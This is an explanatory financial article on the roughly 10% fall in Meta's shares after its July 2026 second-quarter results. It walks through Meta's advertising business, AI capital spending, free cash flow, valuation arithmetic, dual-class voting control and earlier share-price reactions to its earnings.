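# Why Meta's shares fell about 10% after Zuckerberg's personal-agent forecast in July 2026

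## Meta's business, its AI spending and how investors value it

On 29 July 2026 Meta Platforms, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported its second-quarter results. On the conference call, founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg forecast that within five years billions of people would have a personal AI agent, software that acts for them in pursuit of their goals. The shares fell by as much as 10% that evening. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, linked the fall to earnings that missed expectations after costs rose 55%, which is a good reason to consider the forecast separately from the financial news.

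### An advertising company

Meta's main apps are free, and about 3.6 billion people open at least one of them every day. The company makes most of its money by selling ads in these apps. Advertisers set a budget and a goal, such as online sales, and an automated auction picks which ads people see as they scroll through their feeds. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or nearly 98%, came from advertising. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. In 2025 the number rose 12% and the price rose 9%, so advertising revenue grew 22%. Most of the remaining revenue came from Reality Labs, the division for headsets and smart glasses, and from smaller lines such as paid messaging on WhatsApp. Reality Labs took in $2.2 billion in 2025 and lost $19.2 billion.

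Advertising of this kind produces a lot of cash, because users supply most of the content and showing one more ad costs Meta very little. In 2024 Meta's operations generated $91.3 billion in cash. The company spent $39.2 billion of that on servers, buildings and other equipment, which left $52.1 billion. It spent $30.1 billion buying back its own shares, so that each remaining share represents a larger part of the company, and paid $5.1 billion in dividends. It ended the year with about $78 billion in cash and securities.

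In 2025 Meta's operations generated even more cash, $115.8 billion, but the AI build-out nearly doubled investment to $72.2 billion, and the remainder shrank to $43.6 billion. Meta bought back no shares in the last quarter of 2025 or in the first half of 2026. It was now borrowing to fund the build-out, and its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, according to the second-quarter results that Meta (2026) published on 29 July. It still had $90.3 billion in cash and securities.

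### What the AI bet consists of

Meta's current AI effort grew out of the failure of Llama 4, a model it released in April 2025. Reviewers widely panned the model, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg and Wang then recruited researchers from rival laboratories with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. On Meta's own published tests, it was competitive with the leading models but did not beat them across the board.

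Zuckerberg calls the aim "personal superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and "personal" refers to who directs it. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the transcript of the July call, he said Meta wanted to distribute superintelligence widely and let each person use it for whatever matters to them. Fortune had reported the same ambition, "personal superintelligence for everyone", a year earlier. The goal is hard for investors to assess because it has no date, no price and no test of whether Meta has reached it.

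Salaries make up less of the cost than compute, the computing capacity Meta needs to train AI models and run them for users. Compute requires data centers full of specialized chips. The day before its July results, Meta announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In January 2026, Meta expected to invest $115–135 billion over the year. By July it had raised that range to $130–145 billion, nearly twice the 2025 figure.

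Much of this spending is hard to undo. A note to Meta's accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), lists $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun on 31 March 2026, mainly for data centers and some lasting as long as 30 years. It also lists $237.7 billion of contracts that Meta cannot cancel, mostly for servers, network equipment and computing capacity from other companies.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google were building data centers on a similar scale, but they rented much of their capacity to outside customers, so new data centers started earning revenue quickly. Meta had no such business in July 2026, though Zuckerberg said one was coming. Meta had to recoup its spending on data centers mainly through its own products. Better-targeted ads were already bringing in money, but new services mostly were not.

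Personal agents are one of the new services. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent carries out tasks. If a washing machine breaks down, a chatbot can explain the likely fault and suggest how to find a repairer. A personal agent would write to several repairers, compare their quotes, book a visit for a time when the owner is home and follow up if nobody came. In July 2026 Meta had a chatbot, Meta AI, but had not released a personal agent. It did have business agents, which talk to customers and complete sales inside WhatsApp and Messenger. More than a million businesses were using them each week.

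### What a share price measures

A share is a claim on a slice of all the cash that a company will produce for its owners in future. To put a price on it today, investors mark down the distant amounts for two reasons. Money in hand could be earning a return elsewhere in the meantime, and money promised may never arrive. Both go into a single yearly percentage, the discount rate. If the rate is *r*, an amount *C* that arrives in *t* years is worth

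C / (1 + r)^t

today. At a rate of 10%, $100 in five years' time is worth $62 now, and $100 in ten years' time is worth $39. The same sum in reverse shows what an investment has to achieve: a company that spends $100 today must get back $161 in five years just to break even. A new product can therefore find plenty of users, earn more than it cost, and still have been a poor use of shareholders' money if the earnings come late.

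If a company's cash grows at a steady rate *g* forever, the discounted amounts add up to next year's cash divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the discount rate. For example, if a share will earn its owner $5 in cash next year, the discount rate is 9% and growth is 4%, the share is worth $5 / 0.05, or $100. If investors come to expect growth of 3.5% instead, it is worth $5 / 0.055, or about $91. Its value falls by about 9% even though next year's cash is unchanged. Raising the discount rate by half a percentage point, because the future looks riskier, would have the same effect. Nobody can observe either rate directly, so the size of a fall does not show which belief changed.

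A share's price already reflects what investors expect. It moves when news differs from those expectations, so shares can fall even when results look good. Suppose three analysts forecast that a bakery chain will make profits of $2.60, $2.70 and $2.80 per share. The average, $2.70, is the consensus, though it differs slightly between data providers because they poll different analysts. The chain then reports a profit of $25 million, which over its 10 million shares gives earnings per share of $2.50. That is well above last year's $2.20, but anyone who bought at a price based on $2.70 has overpaid. Analysts also publish price targets, which are estimates of where a share will trade, usually in twelve months. An analyst with a $60 target for the bakery might now lower it to $55.

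Expectations about later years matter as much, and they come mainly from guidance, the company's own forecast. If the bakery says it will spend $30 million on ovens next year and analysts had assumed $20 million, the shares may fall before it orders any. Meta's results for the first quarter of 2026 included both kinds of surprise. S&P Global (2026) noted that Meta had $12.4 billion of cash left after investment, against the $3.1 billion analysts expected, largely because some AI spending had slipped to a later date. In the same announcement, Meta raised its investment plans for the year above the consensus. Strong results had not protected the shares in October 2025 either. The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported that they fell after Meta warned of much higher expenses.

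Most large American companies publish results when the stock market is closed. Meta (2026) had scheduled its July results for after the 4 p.m. close in New York and its earnings call for 4:30, so the first reaction came in after-hours trading. Fewer people trade then, so a few orders can move the price sharply. The bakery's share might close at $50, fall 8% to $46 within minutes of the announcement, and open the next morning at $48.

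### Why the cash goes first and the profit later

Suppose the bakery chain sells $100 million of bread a year and pays $60 million for flour, wages and rent. Ignoring tax, its operations bring in $40 million in cash. It then spends $30 million on ovens. Spending on things that last for years is called capital expenditure, or capex. The cash left after capex, here $10 million, is called free cash flow.

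To calculate profit, accountants spread the cost of the ovens over the five years they will last, deducting $6 million a year as depreciation. Operating income, the profit before interest and tax, is therefore $100 million minus $60 million minus $6 million, or $34 million. The operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, is 34%. If the chain buys no more ovens, its free cash flow rises back to $40 million in the second year, while operating income stays at $34 million. Over the five years, both add up to $170 million.

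If the chain goes on buying $30 million of ovens every year, the charges pile up:

| Year | Capex ($ million) | Free cash flow ($ million) | Depreciation ($ million) | Operating income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 34 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Free cash flow drops by the full amount of the spending in the first year. Profit is higher at first, then falls until it equals free cash flow. The table shows the pessimistic case, in which the extra ovens lead to no extra bread sales. If sales grow fast enough, profit need not fall.

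In 2025, Meta's operating income rose 20% and its operating margin barely moved, from 42% to 41%, while its free cash flow fell 16%. Capital expenditure was $72.2 billion and depreciation only $18.6 billion, so most of that year's spending had not yet been deducted from profit. Depreciation had not even begun on some of it, because companies normally start depreciating a building or a server when it goes into use. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, which reproduces a table from the annual report, lists $50.5 billion of unfinished construction at the end of 2025.

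Depreciation also depends on how long a company expects its equipment to last. In 2025, Meta began spreading the cost of certain servers and network equipment over five and a half years, longer than before, which lowered that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion without saving any cash (Meta, 2025). Free cash flow is harder to change through such estimates, which is one reason investors watch it.

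When Meta calculates free cash flow, it counts repayments on finance leases as capex. These leases are rental contracts that work much like buying on credit. The company also cautions that free cash flow is not money it can spend as it likes. For example, the measure does not deduct the $18.4 billion Meta paid in 2025 for taxes connected with employees' share awards.

### Who decides

Unlike shareholders in most listed companies, who can in principle vote out directors for approving a spending plan they dislike, Meta's shareholders need Zuckerberg's support to do so. Meta's publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares. His Class B shares make up about 13.5% of all Meta's shares and give him 60.8% of the votes.

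In May 2026 a pension fund proposed moving to one vote per share. Meta's board opposed this, arguing that the existing structure lets management concentrate on the long term. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) reports 1.31 billion votes for the proposal and 3.65 billion against. Zuckerberg's Class B shares alone carry about 3.42 billion votes. If he cast them all against it, roughly 85% of the other votes, excluding abstentions, supported the proposal.

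An investor who thinks the AI spending is unwise can therefore complain or sell. Selling does not stop the plan, but it puts some pressure on the company, because Meta pays its staff partly in shares ($20.4 billion worth in 2025) and must give them more shares for the same pay when the price is low.

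## How investors reacted to Meta's AI plans before July 2026

Meta's shares fell between 8% and 12% on the day after three of its quarterly reports between April 2024 and April 2026. They rose more than 10% after two others. Meta planned to spend more on AI all five times, so higher spending alone cannot explain why the shares fell after some reports and rose after others.

Critics of Meta's AI spending often bring up its earlier bet on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. The company, then called Facebook, renamed itself Meta in 2021 as it invested heavily in the idea. On 3 February 2022 it lost more than $230 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday* (2022). Few people took to the virtual worlds, and Reality Labs was still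 losing $4.0 billion a quarter in early 2026. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, sees a parallel because Meta is "once again spending ahead of proven product demand", according to Tangermann's *Mark Zuckerberg's Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (2026). The 2022 fall in the share price is weaker evidence for the parallel, because the Associated Press attributed it to a poor revenue outlook.

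### April 2024 to October 2025

In April 2024 Meta reported a better first-quarter profit than analysts had expected. But its sales forecast for the following quarter was below their expectations, and it planned more capital expenditure, according to Bloomberg's *Tech stocks tumble after Meta misses on earnings* (2024). Zuckerberg then told investors that Meta's AI work could need "several years" to grow and start making money. He listed possible sources of revenue, including business messaging, ads inside AI conversations and fees for larger models.

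The shares fell by as much as 16% on 25 April and closed at $441.38, down 10.6%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost only 0.5%. In *Meta loses nearly $200 billion in value after Mark Zuckerberg announcement*, published about twenty minutes after trading opened, Griffin (2024) attributed the sell-off to the "several years" remark. This is plausible, because at a discount rate of 10%, a profit that arrives three years later than investors had assumed is worth 25% less today. But the weak sales forecast would have hurt the shares even without any remark about AI, because it concerned the advertising business, which earned nearly all of Meta's money.

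Investors' reactions were mixed over the next year. On 31 October 2024, Meta's shares fell even though its profit had again beaten forecasts, on a day when the market fell 1.9% (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 10/31/2024*, 2024). On 1 May 2025, the shares rose after profit beat forecasts again (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 5/1/2025*, 2025).

The closest comparison with July 2026 is July 2025, when Zuckerberg's message was very similar. On the morning of 30 July 2025, he published a memo and a video promising a "personal superintelligence" that would help people achieve their goals. That afternoon, Meta reported earnings of $7.14 per share, 21% above the $5.88 that analysts expected, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat*. Revenue also beat expectations, and Meta forecast at least $47.5 billion of revenue for the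 following quarter, above the $46.2 billion that analysts had expected.

Meta's finance chief also signaled a sharp rise in capital expenditure for 2026 in the same results, *Fortune* noted. The shares still rose 11.3% the next day to close at $773.44, while the S&P 500 slipped 0.4%, according to that day's *Stock Market Update*. A year later Zuckerberg was still promising personal superintelligence, but this time earnings fell short of analysts' consensus forecast.

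Meta's shares lost the whole gain within three months. In October 2025 Meta reported earnings of $1.05 per share, after a $15.9 billion non-cash tax charge. Without the charge, earnings would have been $7.25 per share, above analysts' consensus forecast of $6.72. Meta raised the lower end of its 2025 capital expenditure forecast from $66 billion to $70 billion and left the upper end at $72 billion. For 2026 it forecast "notably larger" spending but gave no figure.

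The shares fell 7.7% in after-hours trading, the Associated Press reported, and were down 11.3% by the close on 30 October. CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street indexes fall as tech majors drag* (2025) called it their biggest one-day drop in three years. Microsoft also fell that day on worries about AI spending. Bloomberg's *Tech Stocks Slide on Meta's Big AI Spending Plans* (2025) linked Meta's fall to its plans to borrow for AI, and that day's *Stock Market Update* also mentioned the tax charge. The charge probably mattered less, because it barely changed the cash Meta would earn later, while nobody outside the company could yet tell how large "notably larger" would be.

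Several analysts were calmer than the shareholders. Debra Aho Williamson of the research firm Sonata Insights called the spending "absolutely massive" but argued that 26% revenue growth showed AI was already improving Meta's advertising.

### January to April 2026

In late January 2026 Meta forecast its spending for the year. The midpoint of the range, $125 billion, was 73% more than the company had spent in 2025. Meta's shares had fallen in October, but this time they rose, gaining 10.4% on 29 January to reach $738.31, according to the *Stock Market Update* for that day.

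Sales explain much of the difference. Meta's full-year revenue implies just under $60 billion in the last quarter, above the $59 billion at the top of its October forecast. Semafor attributed the rise to Meta's apparent confidence in further expansion and to some investors' fear of missing out. Shares in Microsoft, which was also spending heavily, fell the same day because its cloud growth had slowed.

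The next large move came on 8 April, when Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since the failure of Llama 4, and the shares gained 6.5%. Morningstar's *Meta: Muse Models May Just Be the Spark* explained why investors might care. Muse Spark weakened a main argument against the shares, which was that Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and still had worse models than its rivals.

It is hard to say how much of the 6.5% rise was due to Muse Spark. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose 2.8% that day as fears about the war in Iran eased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026). Sherwood News' *Meta jumps after it releases Superintelligence Labs' first model* reported that Meta's shares were already up before the release and had gained about 9% at one point afterwards. Subtracting the Nasdaq's rise from Meta's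 leaves a little under four percentage points, a rough guess at Muse Spark's effect.

Three weeks later, on 29 April, Meta (2026) reported first-quarter revenue growth of 33% and earnings of $10.44 per share, including a tax benefit of $3.13. Without that benefit, earnings were $7.31 per share, 10% above the consensus of $6.66 cited in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence* (South, 2026). On the call, Zuckerberg promised agents that "understand your goals and then work day and night to help you achieve them", which was most of the vision he presented in July.

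Meta also raised its capital expenditure guidance for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, but left its forecast for total expenses unchanged. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, extra data center costs. Much of the additional money would therefore cover higher prices for equipment Meta already planned to buy, which is worse for shareholders than an expansion that might bring in more revenue.

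On 30 April the shares fell 8.6%, to $611.91, while the S&P 500 gained 1.0%. That day's *Stock Market Update* attributed the fall to the spending increase and a revenue forecast that only matched expectations. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 10% after reporting strong demand for AI. Green (2026), in *Closing Bell*, added that Meta's user numbers had declined. The decline was slight, and Meta said internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia had caused it.

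Meta had about 2.5 billion shares, so a drop of $57 per share took roughly $145 billion off the company's value. Meta had added only $10 billion to one year's spending plan. If the guidance caused most of the fall, investors must have read it as a sign of higher spending or lower returns in later years too.

### Vision, cost and growth

The table sets the main reactions side by side. Earnings leave out the large one-off tax items of October 2025 and April 2026.

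| Trading day | Profit against consensus | Change in spending guidance | Share move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2024 | Above | Higher capex planned | −10.6% |
| 31 July 2025 | $7.14 against $5.88 | Sharp rise signaled for 2026 | +11.3% |
| 30 October 2025 | $7.25 against $6.72 | 2025: $66–72 billion raised to $70–72 billion; 2026: "notably larger" | −11.3% |
| 29 January 2026 | Revenue above Meta's own forecast range | 2026: $115–135 billion, after $72.2 billion in 2025 | +10.4% |
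| 8 April 2026 | No results; release of Muse Spark | None | +6.5% |
| 30 April 2026 | $7.31 against $6.66 | 2026: $115–135 billion raised to $125–145 billion | −8.6% |

Meta's shares rose in July 2025, when Zuckerberg set out his AI vision at length on the day of the results, but fell in April 2026, when he repeated it. The vision may have made either reaction stronger or weaker, but it cannot explain why they went in opposite directions.

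Higher planned spending alone does not explain the falls either, because the largest increase came in January 2026 and the shares jumped. Profit beat the consensus before all three falls, so higher spending combined with a profit miss cannot explain them. But the July 2025 beat was about twice as large as the later two, so a modest beat may not have been enough to make up for the higher costs.

Meta's revenue forecasts match the share-price moves better. The shares fell in April 2024, when the forecast for the next quarter was below what analysts expected. They also fell in October 2025, when the midpoint of Meta's $56–59 billion forecast was almost the same as the analysts' $57.4 billion, and in April 2026, when the forecast was again in line. They rose in July 2025, when the whole forecast range was above expectations, and in January 2026, when Meta's confidence about growth impressed investors.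 This pattern suggests that shareholders accepted higher spending when they could also expect higher sales fairly soon. An editor at the technology publication The Information, whom Semafor quoted in January, had the slightly different view that growth mattered but its cost mattered even more.

Five sets of results cannot establish that the revenue outlook moved the shares. Even if it had no influence, labeling two of the five outlooks "good" at random would match the two rises one time in ten. The real chance of a false match is higher, because the revenue explanation came after three others had failed, and each additional explanation tried makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. The table also omits four of Meta's nine quarterly reports from this period, including those that preceded the fall of October 2024 and the rise of May 2025. Investors also received the profit, the forecasts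 and the spending plans within a couple of hours, so the closing price cannot show how much each contributed.

### From May to the eve of the July results

The shares kept sliding after April. They fell 3% on 17 June, partly because of a report of "atrocious" execution inside Meta's AI reorganization, and traded at about $564 that month. On 1 July they jumped 8.8% on a report that Meta was planning a cloud business to rent out some of its computing capacity. By contrast, an index of chipmakers lost 6.3% that day, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends lower as tech stocks drag S&P 500, Nasdaq* (2026).

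Meta's shares fell about 5% on 2 July, the day Zuckerberg told employees at an internal meeting that the company's bets "haven't come to fruition yet". Webull's *Mark Zuckerberg Said Meta's AI Bets "Haven't Come to Fruition Yet"* put the remark and the fall in one headline. In the original report, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (Paul and Rozen, 2026), he was referring more narrowly to bets on Meta's new structure. In May the company had laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams, partly because executives expected AI agents to take over more of the work.

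Zuckerberg conceded that agent development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He also expected more significant benefits from Meta's AI investments within three to six months. The admission about agents mattered more to shareholders, because in January he had told them to expect new AI products over the coming months and singled out shopping agents. SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (2026) pointed out that none had appeared on Facebook or Instagram by July.

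However, the remark probably did not cause most of the fall. *Meta股价下跌3.52%* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻, reported that the shares were down 3.5%, at $591, by 10:15 a.m. in New York, 45 minutes after trading opened. By midday they had lost more than 4%, according to Webull's *Dow Jones Hits Record High as Chip Bloodbath Sinks Nasdaq 100*, and chipmakers were falling heavily for a second day. Trading Economics' *Nasdaq Sinks, Dow Rises to Record High* offered another explanation, that Meta's plan to sell spare computing capacity suggested it had built too much. Investors had welcomed the same plan a day earlier, so this explanation may have been found only after the shares fell.

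The shares had recovered the loss by 7 July, when they closed at $615.58, slightly above their level before the meeting, but they traded at about $603 the next day (Kearing, 2026, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Stock Price Down 2%*). That was 22% below the close of 31 July 2025, even though operating income in the first quarter of 2026 had grown 30% from a year earlier. The lower share price despite higher earnings was a sign that investors had become warier about Meta's later years well before the July results.

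Analysts' published ratings hardly reflected this. In June, South counted 57 "buy" ratings and no "sell" ratings, with an average price target of $827, 37% above the price on 8 July. MarketBeat had put the average at $840 in May and summarized the ratings as a "Moderate Buy". On 17 July the shares lost another 3% in a sell-off of AI-related companies (Prior, 2026, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Stock Price Slides Over 3%*). The following week Alphabet and Tesla disclosed negative cash flow, and investors sold AI-linked shares again, days before Meta was due to publish its figures.

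## The second-quarter results of 29 July 2026

Meta's revenue grew 28% in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than analysts had expected, but its expenses grew 55%. Profit fell, and the company had almost no cash left after paying for data centers and servers. These are the main figures from the results that Meta published on 29 July, in billions of dollars except for the margin and earnings per share:

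| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 47.52 | 60.80 | +28% |
| Expenses | 27.08 | 42.03 | +55% |
| Operating income | 20.44 | 18.78 | −8% |
| Operating margin | 43% | 31% | −12 points |
| Net income | 18.34 | 15.85 | −14% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $7.14 | $6.18 | −13% |
| Capital expenditure | 17.01 | 31.08 | +83% |
| Free cash flow | 8.55 | 0.78 | −91% |

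PPC Land (2026) mistakenly reported that net income fell 8%, which was the fall in operating income. Net income fell further, mainly because Meta's tax rate rose from 11% to 16%. Other reports gave analysts' forecast for earnings per share as $7.14, but that was Meta's figure from a year earlier.

### Advertising growth and AI's part in it

Advertising brought in $59.4 billion, 27% more than a year earlier. Meta showed 14% more ads, and the average price per ad rose 12%. Exchange rates contributed about one percentage point of the growth.

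AI accounted for some of the rest. On the earnings call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said newer models that predict which ads a person will respond to had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. A conversion is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants.

More conversions can raise ad prices through the auction. Suppose a shop earns $10 on each sale and makes one sale for every 100 times its ad appears. It can afford to bid up to 10 cents per appearance. If sales per appearance rise by 15.7%, it can afford almost 11.6 cents, and competing shops with the same improvement can raise their bids too. AI can also increase the number of ads shown, because better recommendations keep people in the apps longer. Time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10%, which Li attributed largely to such improvements.

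It is unclear how much of the 27% came from AI. Li did not explain how Meta measured the gains in clicks and conversions. She also attributed the higher ad prices to a better economy than in spring 2025, and the larger number of ads partly to user growth and changes in how many ads Meta shows. Advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $75 billion a year through Advantage+, Meta's AI tools for running campaigns. That is nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue, but many of those advertisers would have bought ads without the tools.

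The improvements in ads and recommendations are also weak evidence of how much Meta might earn from personal agents. Meta's apps took in $1.0 billion from sources other than advertising, including paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. This was 73% more than a year earlier but less than 2% of total revenue.

### Why costs grew faster than revenue

Expenses rose by $15.0 billion from a year earlier, while revenue rose by $13.3 billion. Research and development accounted for $8.7 billion of the increase in expenses. General and administrative costs more than doubled, adding $2.9 billion, mostly because of a legal charge.

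Li attributed the increase mainly to pay, infrastructure, legal costs and AI tokens from other companies. AI providers usually charge for the use of their models by the token, a small chunk of text. Excluding severance, pay rose because Meta had hired technical staff over the past year, especially AI specialists. The cost of employees' share awards alone rose 58%, to $7.7 billion. Infrastructure costs rose because of depreciation, data center operating costs and cloud capacity rented from other companies.

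Depreciation rose 46% to $6.4 billion, which accounts for only $2.0 billion of the $15.0 billion. Meta invested $31.1 billion during the quarter, nearly five times its depreciation. If all of that had gone to servers that last five and a half years, the purchases would eventually add $1.4 billion to expenses every quarter. The real figure is lower because some of the money went to buildings, which last longer.

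Roytburg noted that operating income from Meta's apps fell from $25.0 billion to $23.4 billion, and concluded that the core business had grown its revenue but made less money. This is correct as reported, but the $1.6 billion fall is smaller than the legal charge. If the whole charge was counted against the apps, their operating income would have risen about 3% without it.

### The profit miss and the one-off charges

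The quarter's expenses included $2.40 billion for legal proceedings and $1.18 billion of severance for the employees Meta laid off in May. The legal charge was an unpleasant surprise for investors, according to *Meta reveals $2.4bn in legal costs* (Swift, 2026). Meta was defending itself in trials over claims that it had designed its apps to be addictive to young people, but it did not identify the cases behind the charge.

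To estimate what Meta would have earned without the two charges, add them back, subtract the tax Meta would have paid on the extra profit, and divide by the number of shares. Meta did not publish the tax effect, so this calculation assumes its overall rate for the quarter, 16%:

- Charges before tax: $2.40 billion + $1.18 billion = $3.58 billion
- After tax: $3.58 billion × 0.84 = $3.01 billion
- Per share: $3.01 billion / 2.566 billion shares = $1.17
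- Adjusted earnings per share: $6.18 + $1.17 = $7.35

Meta's adjusted earnings of $7.35 per share beat three of four consensus estimates. AP's *Meta Platforms* (2026) gave a consensus of $7.10 from a Zacks survey, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) cited $7.19 from a FactSet poll, and Quartz (2026) gave $7.22 from CNBC. Earnings fell five cents short of the fourth estimate, the $7.40 shown on Google's finance page.

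Adjusted earnings would be $7.28 if the legal charge brought tax relief at the US federal rate of 21%, and $7.50 if it brought none.

A bigger uncertainty is whether analysts, who had known about the layoffs for two months, had already allowed for the severance. If all of them had, only the legal charge surprised them. Adding back that charge alone gives $6.97, which closes about three-quarters of the gap to $7.22 and nearly two-thirds of the gap to $7.40. The one-off charges therefore explain most, and possibly all, of the miss.

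Meta's expenses were 8.4% above the consensus forecast and its operating income was 12.6% below it, according to *Meta postQ* (Sharma and Kyal, 2026). These percentages imply forecasts of about $38.8 billion for expenses and $21.5 billion for operating income. Without the two charges, expenses would have been $38.4 billion and operating income $22.4 billion, both better than forecast. Excluding only the legal charge, operating income would have been $21.2 billion, slightly below the forecast.

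The legal charge was arguably not a one-off, though. Meta warned in the same release that further trials over young users could lead to a material loss, and in August it announced another legal charge of about $10 billion. Investors had reason to treat some legal costs as a regular expense. If the July charges never recurred, they would cost shareholders $1.17 per share once, about 0.2% of a $586 share price, which is far too little to justify a fall of around 10%.

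The operating margin was a more lasting concern. It fell 12 points from 43% a year earlier, and would have been 37% without the charges, so about half of the fall came from ordinary costs. At the previous year's margin, Meta's operating income for the quarter, excluding the charges, would have been $3.8 billion higher.

The comparison with the first quarter is even less favorable. Revenue rose 8%, but expenses without the charges rose 15%. Operating income without the charges was $22.4 billion, down from Meta's first-quarter figure of $22.9 billion. In 2025 it had risen 16% between the same two quarters.

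### Why almost no free cash flow remained

Meta's operations generated $31.86 billion in cash. It paid $30.12 billion for property and equipment and $0.96 billion in finance-lease repayments, which together make up its capital expenditure:

$31.86 billion − $30.12 billion − $0.96 billion = $0.78 billion

A year earlier the same calculation gave $25.56 billion − $16.54 billion − $0.47 billion, or $8.55 billion. Cash from operations had grown by $6.3 billion since then, but capital expenditure had grown by $14.1 billion.

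Operating cash flow could rise while profit fell, partly because depreciation and share awards reduce profit without using cash. An increase in bills that Meta had recorded but not yet paid also added $5.9 billion to operating cash flow. The legal charge may have been among those bills. If so, the charge that explains most of the profit miss did little or nothing to reduce free cash flow.

Low tax payments also helped free cash flow. Meta paid $1.5 billion in income taxes during the quarter, compared with $5.1 billion a year earlier. If it had paid $5.1 billion again, free cash flow would have been about −$2.9 billion. Meta also owed suppliers $7.0 billion more than it had in December. Its cash-flow statement suggests that most of the increase was for equipment and construction, so more payments were still to come.

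### What Meta expected for the rest of the year

Meta forecast third-quarter revenue of $61–64 billion. The midpoint, $62.5 billion, was about 1% below the $63.1 billion analysts expected. It implied growth of 22% from a year earlier, down from 28% in the second quarter. Meta expected exchange rates to reduce that growth by about one percentage point.

This was a mild disappointment at most. Meta's revenue had come in near the top of its forecast range in both of the previous quarters, and the top of the new range was above the consensus. Sharma and Kyal found that analysts' average forecast for the quarter rose slightly after the results, to $63.2 billion. Revenue eventually came to $64.6 billion, above the top of the range. But the July forecast, like those before the share price falls of October 2025 and April 2026, gave investors no unexpected growth to offset the higher costs.

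For the full year, Meta raised only the lower ends of its ranges for expenses and capital expenditure. Subtracting what it had spent in the first half shows what remained for the second (all figures in billions of dollars):

| | April guidance for 2026 | July guidance for 2026 | First half | Left for second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | 162–169 | 165–169 | 75.5 | 89.5–93.5 |
| Capital expenditure | 125–145 | 130–145 | 50.9 | 79–94 |

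Sharma and Kyal wrongly reported Meta's $165–169 billion expense range as its capital expenditure guidance, which would have meant a much larger increase in investment than the company had announced.

Meta raised the lower end of its expense range to include the legal charge. The new range implied expenses of $45–47 billion in each remaining quarter, compared with $38.4 billion in the second quarter excluding the two charges. Meta still expected its 2026 operating income to exceed 2025's. First-half operating income was already $3.7 billion higher than a year earlier, so Meta could meet this forecast even if second-half operating income fell 8% from the second half of 2025.

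Meta's capital expenditure range implied spending of $40–47 billion in each of the last two quarters of the year, while operations had generated about $32 billion in each of the first two. If that continued, Meta would spend $15–30 billion more than its operations brought in over the second half. Roytburd made this calculation on the evening of the results and concluded that the second quarter would be the last of the year with positive free cash flow. Operating cash flow could have grown, especially in the advertising season before Christmas, but it would have had to rise by almost 25% to cover even the lowest planned spending. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported that free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, at −$2.12 billion.

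An attentive investor could have foreseen the shortfall in April. Meta's guidance after the first quarter already implied capital expenditure of $35–42 billion in each remaining quarter, more than its operations were generating. The July results made the shortfall harder to overlook, but the increase in the low end of the guidance added little to it.

Analysts changed their forecasts for 2026 only slightly. Sharma and Kyal reported that estimates of full-year expenses rose 2.5%, or roughly $4 billion, not much more than the two charges. Estimates of capital expenditure rose 1.9%. As in April, changes this small to one year's figures can explain only a small part of the fall in the shares, so investors must have become warier about later years.

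### How Meta financed the build-out

The $784 million of free cash flow did not cover the quarter's $1.35 billion of dividends. Meta also paid $4.3 billion in taxes on employees' share awards. It raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt and spent nothing on buybacks, down from $10.2 billion a year earlier.

The debt came from a bond sale on 30 April, the day after the first-quarter results. Investors placed orders for as much as $96 billion of bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026), so Meta had no trouble borrowing. But nearly all of the bonds carried higher risk premiums than those Meta had sold in October, meaning that lenders demanded more interest to compensate for risk.

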